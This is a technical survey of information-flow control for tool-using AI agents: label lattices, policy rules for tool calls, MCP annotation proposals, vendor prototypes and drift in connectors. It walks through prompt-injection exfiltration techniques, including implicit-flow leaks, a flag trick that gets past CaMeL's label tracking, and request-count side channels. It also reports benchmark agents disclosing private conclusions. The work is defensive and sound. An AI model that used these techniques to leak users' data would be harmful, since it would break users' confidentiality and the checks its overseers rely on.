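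TOP-Bench has 1,000 synthetic cases. In each case, the model receives a request and descriptions of six tools, and selects which to use. It then receives prepared results from those tools and writes an answer. Two to five of the tools are essential, and the result from each essential tool contains both information the task needs and one fragment of the private conclusion. Blocking an essential tool would therefore remove its fragment but also prevent the agent from completing the task.

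Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. The leakage rate was 78.7% when two results were essential and 93.4% when five were. Prompts asking for restraint helped less than they had with GPT-5.4 in *MCPHunt*. Among four models tested with step-by-step reasoning on, the best prompt reduced the average rate from 81.4% to 69.8%. Additional training reduced one model's rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on separate test cases.

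The 88.6% figure comes from cases that the researchers designed so that the private conclusion was always available. The judge checked only whether the answer stated or clearly implied that conclusion, not who would read the answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents commonly expose people's secrets this way. Some of the conclusions are also less alarming than a secret job search. In one published case, the sensitive fact is that a person has "packet addressing signals" in a network trace.

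*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) found lower leak rates than TOP-Bench when the fragments came from separate conversations. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a public directory might later show that the code stands for a counselling programme. An agent with long-term memory could then mention the counselling in an ordinary packing list. Across six memory systems, one small model made the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of 288 cases, and in 22.9% when it received the complete history. Part of the gap probably comes from the paper's stricter definition of a leak, which required the answer to link the person to the service, the place and the date in at least two of three attempts.

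Database designers have long known a version of this problem. If a payroll database allows only totals, someone can still work out one employee's salary by requesting the department's total with and without that employee and subtracting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that permissions must cover what an agent derives from its tools as well as each individual call.

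A guard that searches for marked strings would miss the conclusion in the expense report because its words don't appear in any tool result. A rule based on sources could catch it by stopping anything derived from the employee's bank statement or search history from reaching the manager. But the legitimate expenses also come from the bank statement, so the rule would block them too unless someone approved their release.

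## Labels on data and the check before each action

Information-flow control (IFC) restricts where data can go according to where it came from. Software labels everything an agent reads, gives derived data the combined labels of its sources, and checks the labels before each tool call. Ordinary code does the checking, so an injected instruction cannot override the result.

The idea is much older than language models. Computer systems of the 1970s mostly controlled who could open a file, not what programs then did with its contents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) separated the right to read information from the right to pass it on. In this model every file, variable and user has a security class, and a relation between classes determines where information may go. In a military system, for example, information may move from a confidential file into a top secret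 one but not back. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

Denning also proposed that a compiler could check a program's flows before the program ran, and *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes this method in detail. An ordinary agent has no program to check in advance, because the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. The software therefore has to track labels while the agent works.

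### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

Costa and colleagues apply Denning's structure to agents. In the simplest version, an integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to":

T ⊑ U  and  L ⊑ H

Trust labels and secrecy labels are each ordered from less restricted to more restricted. Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, and public data may go anywhere that secrets may go, but the reverse is not true.

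The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So T ⊔ U = U, and L ⊔ H = H. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

Denning explained why the join has to be exactly this strict. If a program could send the sum *a* + *b* to a place where it could not send *a*, it could set *b* to zero and send *a* there anyway. But if *a* and *b* may each go to the same place, blocking their combination achieves nothing, because the recipient could combine them.

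Labels therefore give only limited protection to inferred secrets, such as the job search that an agent pieced together from an employee's expenses. If the manager is allowed to read each source, the join of the sources' labels also allows the manager to read the conclusion.

Most companies need more than two levels of secrecy because different people are allowed to see different data. A confidentiality label can instead list the authorized readers. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, because only someone who may read all the sources may read what is derived from them. If *x* is open to {A, B, C} and *y* to {B, C, D}, text derived from both is open to {B, C}. Removing readers makes a label more restrictive, which places it higher in the order. Integrity labels can similarly list everyone who might have written the data. Their join is the union of the lists, because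 any of those people could have influenced the result.

A complete label is a pair, such as (untrusted, {Alex}).

### Two emails and a reply

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a possible leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. An agent working alone might send them to Marco, trying to be helpful.

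Priya's email is readable by {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's by {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the software won't let the agent send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the email, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out.

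The software doesn't check what the reply says. It would also stop a reply to Marco that said only "Thanks, I'll call you tomorrow", because it can't determine whether the sales figures influenced those words. It would even stop a reply to Priya about her own figures, since she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. The order of work also matters, because the reply to Marco would have passed if the agent had sent it before opening Priya's email, when the label would have been {Alex, Marco}. This build-up of restrictions, called label creep, is the main practical weakness of using a single label for the whole context.

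### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop as follows.

1. The context starts out trusted and public, on the assumption that only the user and the developer have written in it.
2. The model proposes a tool call. Anything in the context could have influenced it, so the software gives the context's label to the choice of tool and to every argument.
3. A policy engine, which is a separate program that the model does not control, compares these labels with the rule for that tool. In Microsoft's version it then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.
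4. If the call goes ahead, its result receives the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on all the data the tool read. Data that the tool writes receives the same label, so a secret that the agent saves in a file is still secret when the agent opens the file again.
5. The software adds the result to the context and updates the context's label to ℓ<sub>context</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>result</sub>. The model then proposes its next call.

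In this simple loop the context's label can only become more restrictive. If Alex's agent counts authenticated mail from colleagues as trusted, and then reads a message from a stranger, the label changes like this:

| What enters the context | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| Priya's email | Trusted, {Alex, Priya} | Trusted, {Alex, Priya} |
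| Marco's email | Trusted, {Alex, Marco} | Trusted, {Alex} |
| A stranger's email | Untrusted, {Alex, stranger} | Untrusted, {Alex} |

An agent can continue its task after a call is blocked. In FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built on this loop, the model receives a message that the call violated a policy and can try another approach. When Microsoft's policy engine instead prompts the user for approval, the dialog can show who would gain access to the data. The user can then decide whether those people should have it, rather than approving "send message" without that information.

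The same loop works for agents that operate a browser. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats clicking, typing and navigating as the tool calls, and asks the user to approve any that break the rules. The researchers made their test deliberately harsh by letting the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had seen untrusted content. SPIDES still blocked every attack with all five models. The design is meant to guarantee that result, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the design correctly. But it also shows how IFC differs from training a model to resist injections, since the protection here doesn't depend on how often the model obeys them.

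### Two rules for tool calls

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider two rules from Costa and colleagues sufficient for most practical cases. Suppose the agent calls a tool *f* with arguments *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>. Let ℓ<sub>f</sub> be the label on the decision to call *f*, and ℓ<sub>1</sub>, …, ℓ<sub>n</sub> the labels on the arguments.

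The trusted-action rule covers consequential actions. In Costa and colleagues' version, the call may go ahead only if

ℓ<sub>f</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> has integrity T.

Kolluri and colleagues let the developer choose which arguments must be trusted. A bank transfer might need a trusted recipient and amount, but not a trusted reference line. In the simple loop this choice makes no difference, because all the arguments have the context's label.

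The permitted-flow rule covers tools that send data out. If the data has the reader list *S* and would go to the recipients *R*, the call may go ahead only if

*R* ⊆ *S*.

For an email, *R* is the people it is addressed to. For a group chat, *R* is all the members, and for a public web page, *R* is everyone.

On its own, the trusted-action rule stops a planted instruction in an invoice from causing a payment, because the agent has read the invoice by the time it tries to pay. It doesn't stop an agent from copying a customer's details from the company database into a public bug report, because the database is a trusted source. The permitted-flow rule stops both the bug report and the theft of private code through GitHub's server. But it still lets an injection make the agent delete files, or send a colleague a false message that contains only what the colleague may read. Costa and colleagues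 say this rule limits the effect of an injection but doesn't prevent it.

A developer can require one rule, either or both:

| Situation | Trusted-action only | Permitted-flow only | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted context, permitted readers | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted context, new readers | Allow | Stop | Allow | Stop |
| Untrusted context, permitted readers | Stop | Allow | Allow | Stop |
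| Untrusted context, new readers | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Kolluri and colleagues use the trusted-action rule for consequential actions in general, and accept either rule for tools that send data.

### Releases that an attacker cannot influence

There is a precise reason for accepting either rule. People often want to share confidential data with someone new. For example, Alex might decide that Marco should have the sales figures after all and tell the agent to send them. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification. The danger is that an attacker who can trigger the release, or change what it contains, can use it to steal data.

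Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call declassification robust if attackers can affect neither what information a system releases nor whether it releases any. They give the example of a program that copies a secret *z* to a public place if a condition *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the release happens, and one who can put a different secret into *z* controls what gets out. Someone checking a robust system therefore only needs to ask whether its releases are acceptable when nobody interferes.

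An agent has this property if each of its actions must satisfy at least one of the two rules. A message that gives data to readers who aren't permitted to see it breaks the permitted-flow rule, so the agent can send it only if it satisfies the trusted-action rule. That rule requires a trusted context, so no attacker's text could have prompted the release or determined its contents. A message that goes only to permitted readers can't leak data, even if the context contains untrusted text.

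Robust declassification protects against attackers but not against the agent's own mistakes. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member may read the content, and otherwise asks the user. If a company applied the same policy to Alex's inbox and counted colleagues' mail as trusted, Marco would receive the sales figures. The check in the email example catches this only if the company requires the permitted-flow rule or treats colleagues' mail as untrusted.

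Costa and colleagues justify the looser policy by assuming that a release from a trusted context is intentional. That assumption is doubtful, given the needless copying of credentials reported in *MCPHunt*. A company that worries about accidental releases should require the permitted-flow rule for its most sensitive data and have the user approve any exceptions.

### What the agent's choices can reveal

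The rules follow data as it moves from a source into an argument, but an outsider can also learn something from what the agent chooses to do. Denning gave the example of a one-line program, "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0". If *b* was not zero beforehand, anyone who reads *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, even if the program left *b* unchanged. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which a program copies the data or computes with it.

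*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an attack in which an injected instruction makes an agent email the word "rich!" to an attacker if a customer's balance is above a threshold. The message contains no figure from the account, but it reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

The simple loop would stop this email because the model chose the word after reading the balance, so the word has the balance's label. But the permitted-flow rule has nothing to test when a call sends no arguments. If a tool refreshes a public status page and takes no arguments, anyone watching the page can see whether the agent called it. Each choice to call the tool or not reveals at most one bit. Leaking a 128-bit access key would take at least 128 such choices, which is slow but possible for an injection that controls what the agent does next.

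Costa and colleagues are open about this gap. They promise only a property called explicit secrecy, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit Secrecy*, defined to pin down what taint tracking achieves. Let *g* be the combined effect that an agent's actions have on stored data, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> mean that two versions of that data agree on everything public. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run,

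*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> implies *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>).

Under this definition, repeating the same actions on data with different secrets would produce the same public results. Because the definition holds the actions fixed, it does not cover any influence the secrets had on which actions the agent took.

Non-interference covers this influence. It requires that two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets look identical to an outsider, whatever the agent decides.

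Explicit secrecy rejects some programs that satisfy non-interference, so it is not simply a weaker form of it. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that prints the secret *h* if *h* is zero, and otherwise prints 0. The program always prints 0, so it reveals nothing and satisfies non-interference. Explicit secrecy rejects it because one path prints the secret variable. A tracker can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real leaks.

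*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES detected 17 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action only through the agent's choices. FIDES also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which the data had not propagated. NeuroTaint, a competing tracker presented in the paper, detected 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm on the same cases. The cases come from a test of NeuroTaint, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

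### Why not demand non-interference?

Full non-interference rules out features that people need. For example, a login page that rejects a password reveals that the correct one is different. Myers and colleagues observe that real systems leak some sensitive information as part of their intended function.

Costa and colleagues argue that non-interference would essentially prevent an agent from making any call with a publicly visible effect after any call that may read a secret. An agent that had opened one confidential email could no longer update a public web page, even if the update had nothing to do with the email. They regard explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, rely on the same compromise.

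The precedent is only partly reassuring, because Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is riskiest with malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent has much the same choice. The trusted-action rule helps by stopping the injected agent from taking consequential actions, but the agent can still signal information through calls that the policy classifies as harmless.

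Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. A program can split off a separate conversation with the model to handle a secret and discard it afterwards, so one confidential email need not restrict everything that follows. The proof does not cover what an outsider could learn from whether a program finishes, and programs may explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted where a task requires it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, another IFC defence, did with its policy checks switched off. This result comes from one set of tasks, but it suggests that how much usefulness an agent loses to non-interference depends heavily on how the agent is built.

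Even careful tracking of choices is easy to get wrong. CaMeL blocks the "rich!" email in its direct form, but Garby and colleagues found a program that gets around the block. The program sets a flag to true, changes it to false if the balance is low, and sends the email if the flag is still true. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL leaves the flag labelled public and the email goes out. Denning described the same problem in 1976 and credited the example to an earlier researcher, Fenton.

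A blocked call can also leak information. CaMeL reruns a failed program in a loop that its label tracking does not cover. If a secret determines whether the policy blocks an attempt, each attempt reveals one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Denning also anticipated this kind of leak, noting that a program could pass a number to its owner by deliberately committing that many violations, if the owner could read the log of aborted operations.

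### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

Both rules depend on correct labels. If a stranger's text is labelled trusted, the rules will treat an injection in it as the user's own wish, and the software will report no violation. SPIDES relies on the operators of trusted websites to mark which parts of a page are confidential or come from outsiders, and it treats unmarked content on those sites as trusted and public. If an operator forgets to mark customer reviews, the people who wrote them can instruct the agent. Treating unmarked content as untrusted and confidential would be safer, but it would restrict agents on every site that had not added labels.

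Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy, and that attacks come only through data. A hostile server could break this assumption by labelling its own text as trusted, or by forwarding a query to people not on the reader list.

The rules also have to cover every channel through which data can leave. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to the user as harmless, but in the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an image address in the answer was enough to send data to an outsider. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. That rule would have caught the simplest of these attacks but not EchoLeak, which used an approved address.

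A program can leak a secret without sending it directly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that fetches the word "ping" as many times as a secret number, so anyone with the access log can learn the number by counting the requests. Timing and error messages can also leak information. The paper recommends capping such loops, combining repeated requests into one, or asking the user before the program does anything that changes data. These measures reduce what an observer can learn, but they make some legitimate programs slower or less convenient.

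Finally, an action can be harmful without moving any data. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which applies flow control to MCP tools, notes that its guarantee restricts the data a request carries but does not ensure that anyone wants the request, so a harmful delete command needs a separate control. The trusted-action rule would stop the deletion if an injection had prompted it. If the agent misunderstood the user and deleted the wrong folder while its context was trusted, both rules would allow the deletion.

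## How labels travel between service providers and the agent

Every check on an agent's actions needs correct labels, but the company that runs the agent often doesn't know enough to assign them. Suppose an agent reads a file from GitHub and then posts to a Microsoft Teams channel. GitHub has the list of people who may read the file, and Microsoft has the list of channel members. Only the host, the application running the agent, can detect that the message may contain text from the file. So GitHub is best placed to label the file, the host has to pass the label along with the text, and someone has to compare the label with the channel's membership before the message is sent.

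Passing labels between companies works only if the companies can rely on each other. In an Internet-Draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin observes that a host trusts each server to limit what its tools do, while the server trusts the host to send vetted arguments. Both assumptions often fail. A prompt injection can change the arguments that the model writes, so Mohiuddin wants servers to treat every argument as untrusted.

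*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes connecting an agent called Enclawed to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The host could read the list of tools that each server declared, but MCP had no way to express which servers the host was allowed to use or how sensitive their data could be. Metere proposes that a host admit a server only with an attestation (a verifiable statement about the server) and a sensitivity level. This would help a company keep unknown servers away from its secrets. However, a single level for a whole server is too coarse for GitHub, where one server supplies both public and private repositories.

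### Four hints about what a tool does

Since its March 2025 revision, MCP has let a server attach four yes-or-no hints about risk to each tool it offers. The Model Context Protocol project's blog post on these annotations gives examples of how a client might use them.

| Hint | Question | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
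| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes delete or overwrite something? | Yes | Warn the user if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content if yes |

By default, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and bring in text written by strangers. But many servers omit the hints, and some clients don't apply the defaults.

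According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, ChatGPT's developer mode marks each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and VS Code asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses tool annotations to decide which calls need approval.

A read-only tool can still leak data. In the Notion attack, the agent sent out a client list through a web search. A developer could accurately mark the search tool as read-only because it changes nothing, and under VS Code's rule it would then run without a prompt. `openWorldHint` is closer to what a data rule needs, but Dumbris points out that it covers both reading outside text and sending data out, and that no hint marks a tool as returning private data. Other proposals would add separate hints for sensitive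 data and for tools that send data out.

A server can also falsely mark a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files, so the specification tells clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

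Hosmer's rule seems slightly too strict. The user can lose files if a server falsely claims that a tool is read-only, whereas a false claim that it is destructive only causes an extra prompt. A client could therefore accept warnings from any server, but accept claims that a tool is safe only from servers it trusts.

Even an accurate hint can't describe the risk of combining tools, such as email search in an agent that can also post to the web. The project's post therefore treats risk as a property of the session, meaning everything connected to the agent during a task.

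Hints also describe a tool's worst case. If a file tool can read or delete, the server has to label it destructive even when the agent only wants to read, which leads to needless prompts. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub, would let a client send the intended arguments in advance and get back hints for that particular call. This would reduce prompts when the server's hints are accurate, but the client would have to trust the server's answer just as it trusts the original hints.

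### The draft trust and sensitivity annotations

The hints describe tools, but information-flow control needs labels on data. Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed adding such labels to MCP in SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal. A server would annotate each result, and the client would send the accumulated annotations with later requests. According to Morrow's summary, the annotations can mark sensitive data, private data, outside content and suspected malicious activity, and record the result's sources. A search that returns both public and private items could annotate each item separately.

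Dumbris describes three propagation rules. Let *s* be the sensitivity level of a session, *b* any one of its yes-or-no marks, and *A* its set of sources. When a result arrives with its own *s*′, *b*′ and *A*′, the client updates them as follows:

*s* ← max(*s*, *s*′)

*b* ← *b* or *b*′

*A* ← *A* ∪ *A*′

For example, if an agent reads a web page and then a medical record, the session is marked as containing outside content and sensitive data, with both sources listed. Each of these rules is a join applied to the whole session, so the draft is prone to label creep.

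No field in Morrow's summary lists who may read the data. A client could determine that Priya's sales figures were private, but not that Priya may see them and Marco may not. It would have to block or ask about every later message, or get the list of readers some other way.

Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) submitted experimental software for the draft in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a policy engine and an example server for a clinic with eight annotated tools, and can mark data as health records, financial data or credentials. Unlike a reader list, such a mark indicates to a client what kind of harm a leak could do.

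The objection to the original hints applies here too. The project's post suggests asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. An annotation that is useful only when true belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tools, which can enforce it. A sensitivity label that decides whether a message may leave seems to be this kind of annotation.

The objection is strong when the server is hostile, but much weaker when only the content is. In the GitHub, Supabase and Copilot attacks, honest services delivered hostile text. GitHub has no reason to lie about whether a repository is private, and users already trust it to keep private repositories private. A label from GitHub would have been useful in that attack, though the same label from an unknown weather server would be of little use.

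SEP-1913 is not part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April 2026 for the group that discusses such proposals, lists it as a draft, and the group can only make recommendations. In late November, the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals did not yet include it. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier to be included. SEP-1913 probably won't be included, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap does not list trust labels among its priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer for review.

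Adding labels to the specification may not be enough. MCP already lets servers annotate content with its intended audience and priority, but according to the roadmap, most developers haven't adopted these annotations and the maintainers may drop them.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made large changes but did not add labels for data. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. A server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model a handle, a short string that the model passes back as an argument. The revision also made it easier to run servers on many machines and tightened the rules for signing in.

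Removing protocol sessions has a limited effect on labels. The host always had to keep the combined label, because no single server sees the whole conversation. If a server needs a record that earlier data was confidential, it can store one with the handle.

Handles create a different problem because they are in the agent's context with everything else. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker who uses an injection to read or plant a handle holds a valid credential. That is true only if the server accepts a handle from anyone who presents it. Kale recommends that servers validate handles on every request. A server that also checks which user a handle belongs to would reject a stolen one. An attacker might still get the victim's own agent to use the wrong one of the victim's handles, and that request would pass the check.

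The new version also puts the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between client and server can make decisions without reading the rest of the message. Such a gateway can block a tool altogether, but it can't apply a rule that depends on labels if the labels are in the message body, where the first working prototypes put them.

### One labelled call

Microsoft and GitHub have built these prototypes without waiting for a change to the specification. MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for additional information, and Microsoft uses it to attach labels to tool calls and results. A label can apply to a whole call or to one part of it. A part without its own label inherits the label of the part that contains it.

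Microsoft's example is a call that posts a message to a Teams channel. Suppose Alex's agent has read a stranger's web page, and now wants to post a message that only Alex and Priya may read. The labels would be:

| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The call as a whole | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The channel (inherited) | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The text of the message | Trusted | Alex and Priya |

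1. Before any of this, the client asks the Teams server for its list of tools. The entry for the posting tool includes a policy, written in a language for access rules called Rego.
2. The model proposes the call, and the client attaches the labels.
3. The policy engine checks the label on the whole call. If it were trusted, the message could go out at once. Here it is untrusted, because the web page may have prompted the call.
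4. The engine then asks Teams who belongs to the channel. If the members are Alex, Priya and Marco, it removes the permitted readers from that list: {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∖ {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}.
5. Somebody is left over, so the client asks Alex whether Marco may see the message. If the channel had only Alex and Priya in it, the message would go out without a prompt.
6. Once Teams has posted the message, it returns a result with its own label, and the client joins this label to the context's.

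The lookup in step 4 improves on a fixed list of safe destinations because people join and leave channels, but it depends on the server providing accurate information. Microsoft lets policies use only read-only, closed-world tools for such lookups, and a client that identifies these tools from hints has to trust that the hints are correct. The server also supplies the policy, so a hostile server could advertise one that allows everything. A client should therefore accept policies only from servers it trusts or write its own.

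### What the prototypes cover

The prototypes are at different stages, and only some of them could produce the call above.

| Prototype | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Labels its results if the client requests this | One label for each whole result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Keeps a context label and checks calls, behind an experimental setting | Covers only some GitHub tools and no other MCP servers |
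| Microsoft Agent Framework | Checks labels before each call, then blocks violations or asks the user | Only for agents that developers build with it and configure this way |
| Labelling gateway | Adds labels and policies to servers that have none | Needs rules for every tool |

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, attaches only its context label to a call, so it would give Alex's message the same label as the web page. The Agent Framework's module can assign labels more precisely because it can keep untrusted text out of the main model's context and have a second model read it, a design called the dual-model pattern.

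GitHub's server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are enough to stop an attacker from stealing private code through a public issue, because the policy blocks an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without interruption.

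The shortcut will sometimes label outsiders' text as trusted. For example, a colleague may have set up a private repository to turn customers' emails into issues, as in the Jira attack, and GitHub's server would label that text trusted. The label "private" also does not distinguish between two private repositories with different members, so an agent could copy code from one to the other unless the policy also checked who could read the destination.

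GitHub (2026) has a more adjustable scheme in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on repositories. An item's integrity level can depend on lists of trusted users and on labels that mark the item as approved or refused. Maintainers can therefore correct a bad default, but they have to look at the items to do so.

Microsoft's description of the prototypes includes no test results, so it doesn't show how often they would interrupt users. The labels are not yet a standard, although Microsoft plans to work towards a proposal with the MCP community. An ordinary client ignores `_meta` fields it doesn't recognize, so it will accept a labelled result from GitHub without enforcing the labels, and the user may not notice.

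### Labels for servers that supply none

Most servers don't label their data, so Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and an unmodified server. To add a server, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that determines their labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which cover mail and Teams.

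This would be a lot of work for a large collection of connectors, the packaged connections to outside services that AI companies list in their directories. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* counted 7,750 tools in Claude's directory and 20,214 callable actions in ChatGPT's at the end of June 2026. A company would need rules only for the tools it uses, but even one connector can have dozens of them.

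Microsoft suggests using MCP's hints as a cheaper substitute:

- Allow read-only, closed-world tools without conditions.
- Allow read-only, open-world tools only if every argument is public.
- Ask the user before running destructive tools.
- Label results from open-world tools untrusted, and results from tools that require signing in private.

The rule for open-world tools would have stopped the Notion agent from putting a private client list into a web search. But the scheme depends on the quality of the hints. A tool with no hints counts as destructive, so users with many unannotated tools would see a prompt almost every time.

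A gateway also can't track what a service does with data after receiving it. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of 487 Claude connectors appear to call a second AI service. Antipov's Russian news report on this research, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (2026), gives the example of a Zoom meeting search that may pass the request to outside models. Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own systems under their own rules. If a company wants to share a confidential document with Zoom but not with Zoom's suppliers, listing Zoom as a permitted reader allows more than the company intended.

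### Connectors that change after approval

A label or policy that was right when a company approved a connector can become wrong if the connector changes. In research that Antipov also reported, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 Claude and ChatGPT connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed. Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools.

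Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, while the number that could write rose from 3 to 10 and the number that were destructive rose from 0 to 4. Slack's connector grew from 14 tools to 32. According to PromptArmor, users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent.

The figure of one change every nine minutes covers the whole collection, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. But a company with ten connectors would still see changes often. If each connector independently had a 37% chance of changing within six weeks, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.63<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%. Most of these changes would be minor. Only 21 connectors, less than 1%, went from purely read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content, and 12 tools changed from read-only to write-capable. Old approvals are most misleading in these cases, though nothing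 in the study suggests that the developers meant harm.

Connectors can now also put instructions into the model's context through a field that ChatGPT added. The number of connectors using this field rose from almost none in early May to 283 by the end of June. Most use it to help the agent work with the connector, but the Aleph connector includes instructions to submit feedback whenever a tool returns misleading or incomplete results. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with.

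An integrity label would not stop this if the host treats connectors' instructions as trusted, as many designs do with tool descriptions. A permitted-flow rule could stop it, as long as Aleph was not on the data's reader list.

Software can detect some changes to a tool. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a fingerprint, a short code computed from a tool's description and input format. The gateway compares tools with stored versions to detect additions, removals and modifications. A company could then require a review before the agent uses a new or modified tool. This would have caught the new Dropbox tools, but it would miss a change in what a tool does if the description and input format stayed the same.

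The July revision of MCP lets a client ask for notices when a server's tool list changes and keep a copy of the list for a period the server suggests. A client that neither asks for notices nor refreshes its copy could keep applying old hints to a tool that can now delete data.

### Controls from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

AI companies' current connector controls mostly determine which tools may run. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* reports that every major AI application lets administrators manage connectors. Claude lets them enable or delete a whole connector, and it also has permissions for individual tools. These permissions would protect against a connector that gains a delete function, but only if new tools start out blocked or need approval.

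OpenAI flags which ChatGPT actions can delete or overwrite data. The number of flagged actions rose from 798 to 2,415 during PromptArmor's study, mainly because the catalogue grew. If OpenAI assesses the actions itself instead of copying the servers' hints, the flags are harder for a dishonest server to fake. But they still concern damage to data more than disclosure, so a tool that only reads and forwards a secret might not be flagged.

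GitHub offers a read-only mode for its own server, and about 17% of users turn it on. Like Supabase's read-only mode, it doesn't stop the agent from sending the data it reads out through another connector.

Google makes agents and also runs servers that other companies' agents use. During PromptArmor's study, Google's Drive connector gained tools to delete, share and overwrite files, and the number of tools marked destructive rose from 9 to 16. A company that had approved an agent to read from Drive would have had to check again whether the agent could now share files with outsiders.

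Anthropic's web-fetching tool and the browser in Google's Antigravity editor limit where data can go based only on the destination. They ignore the label on the data, so they treat a public fact and a customer's password the same way.

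## Tracking labels through a language model

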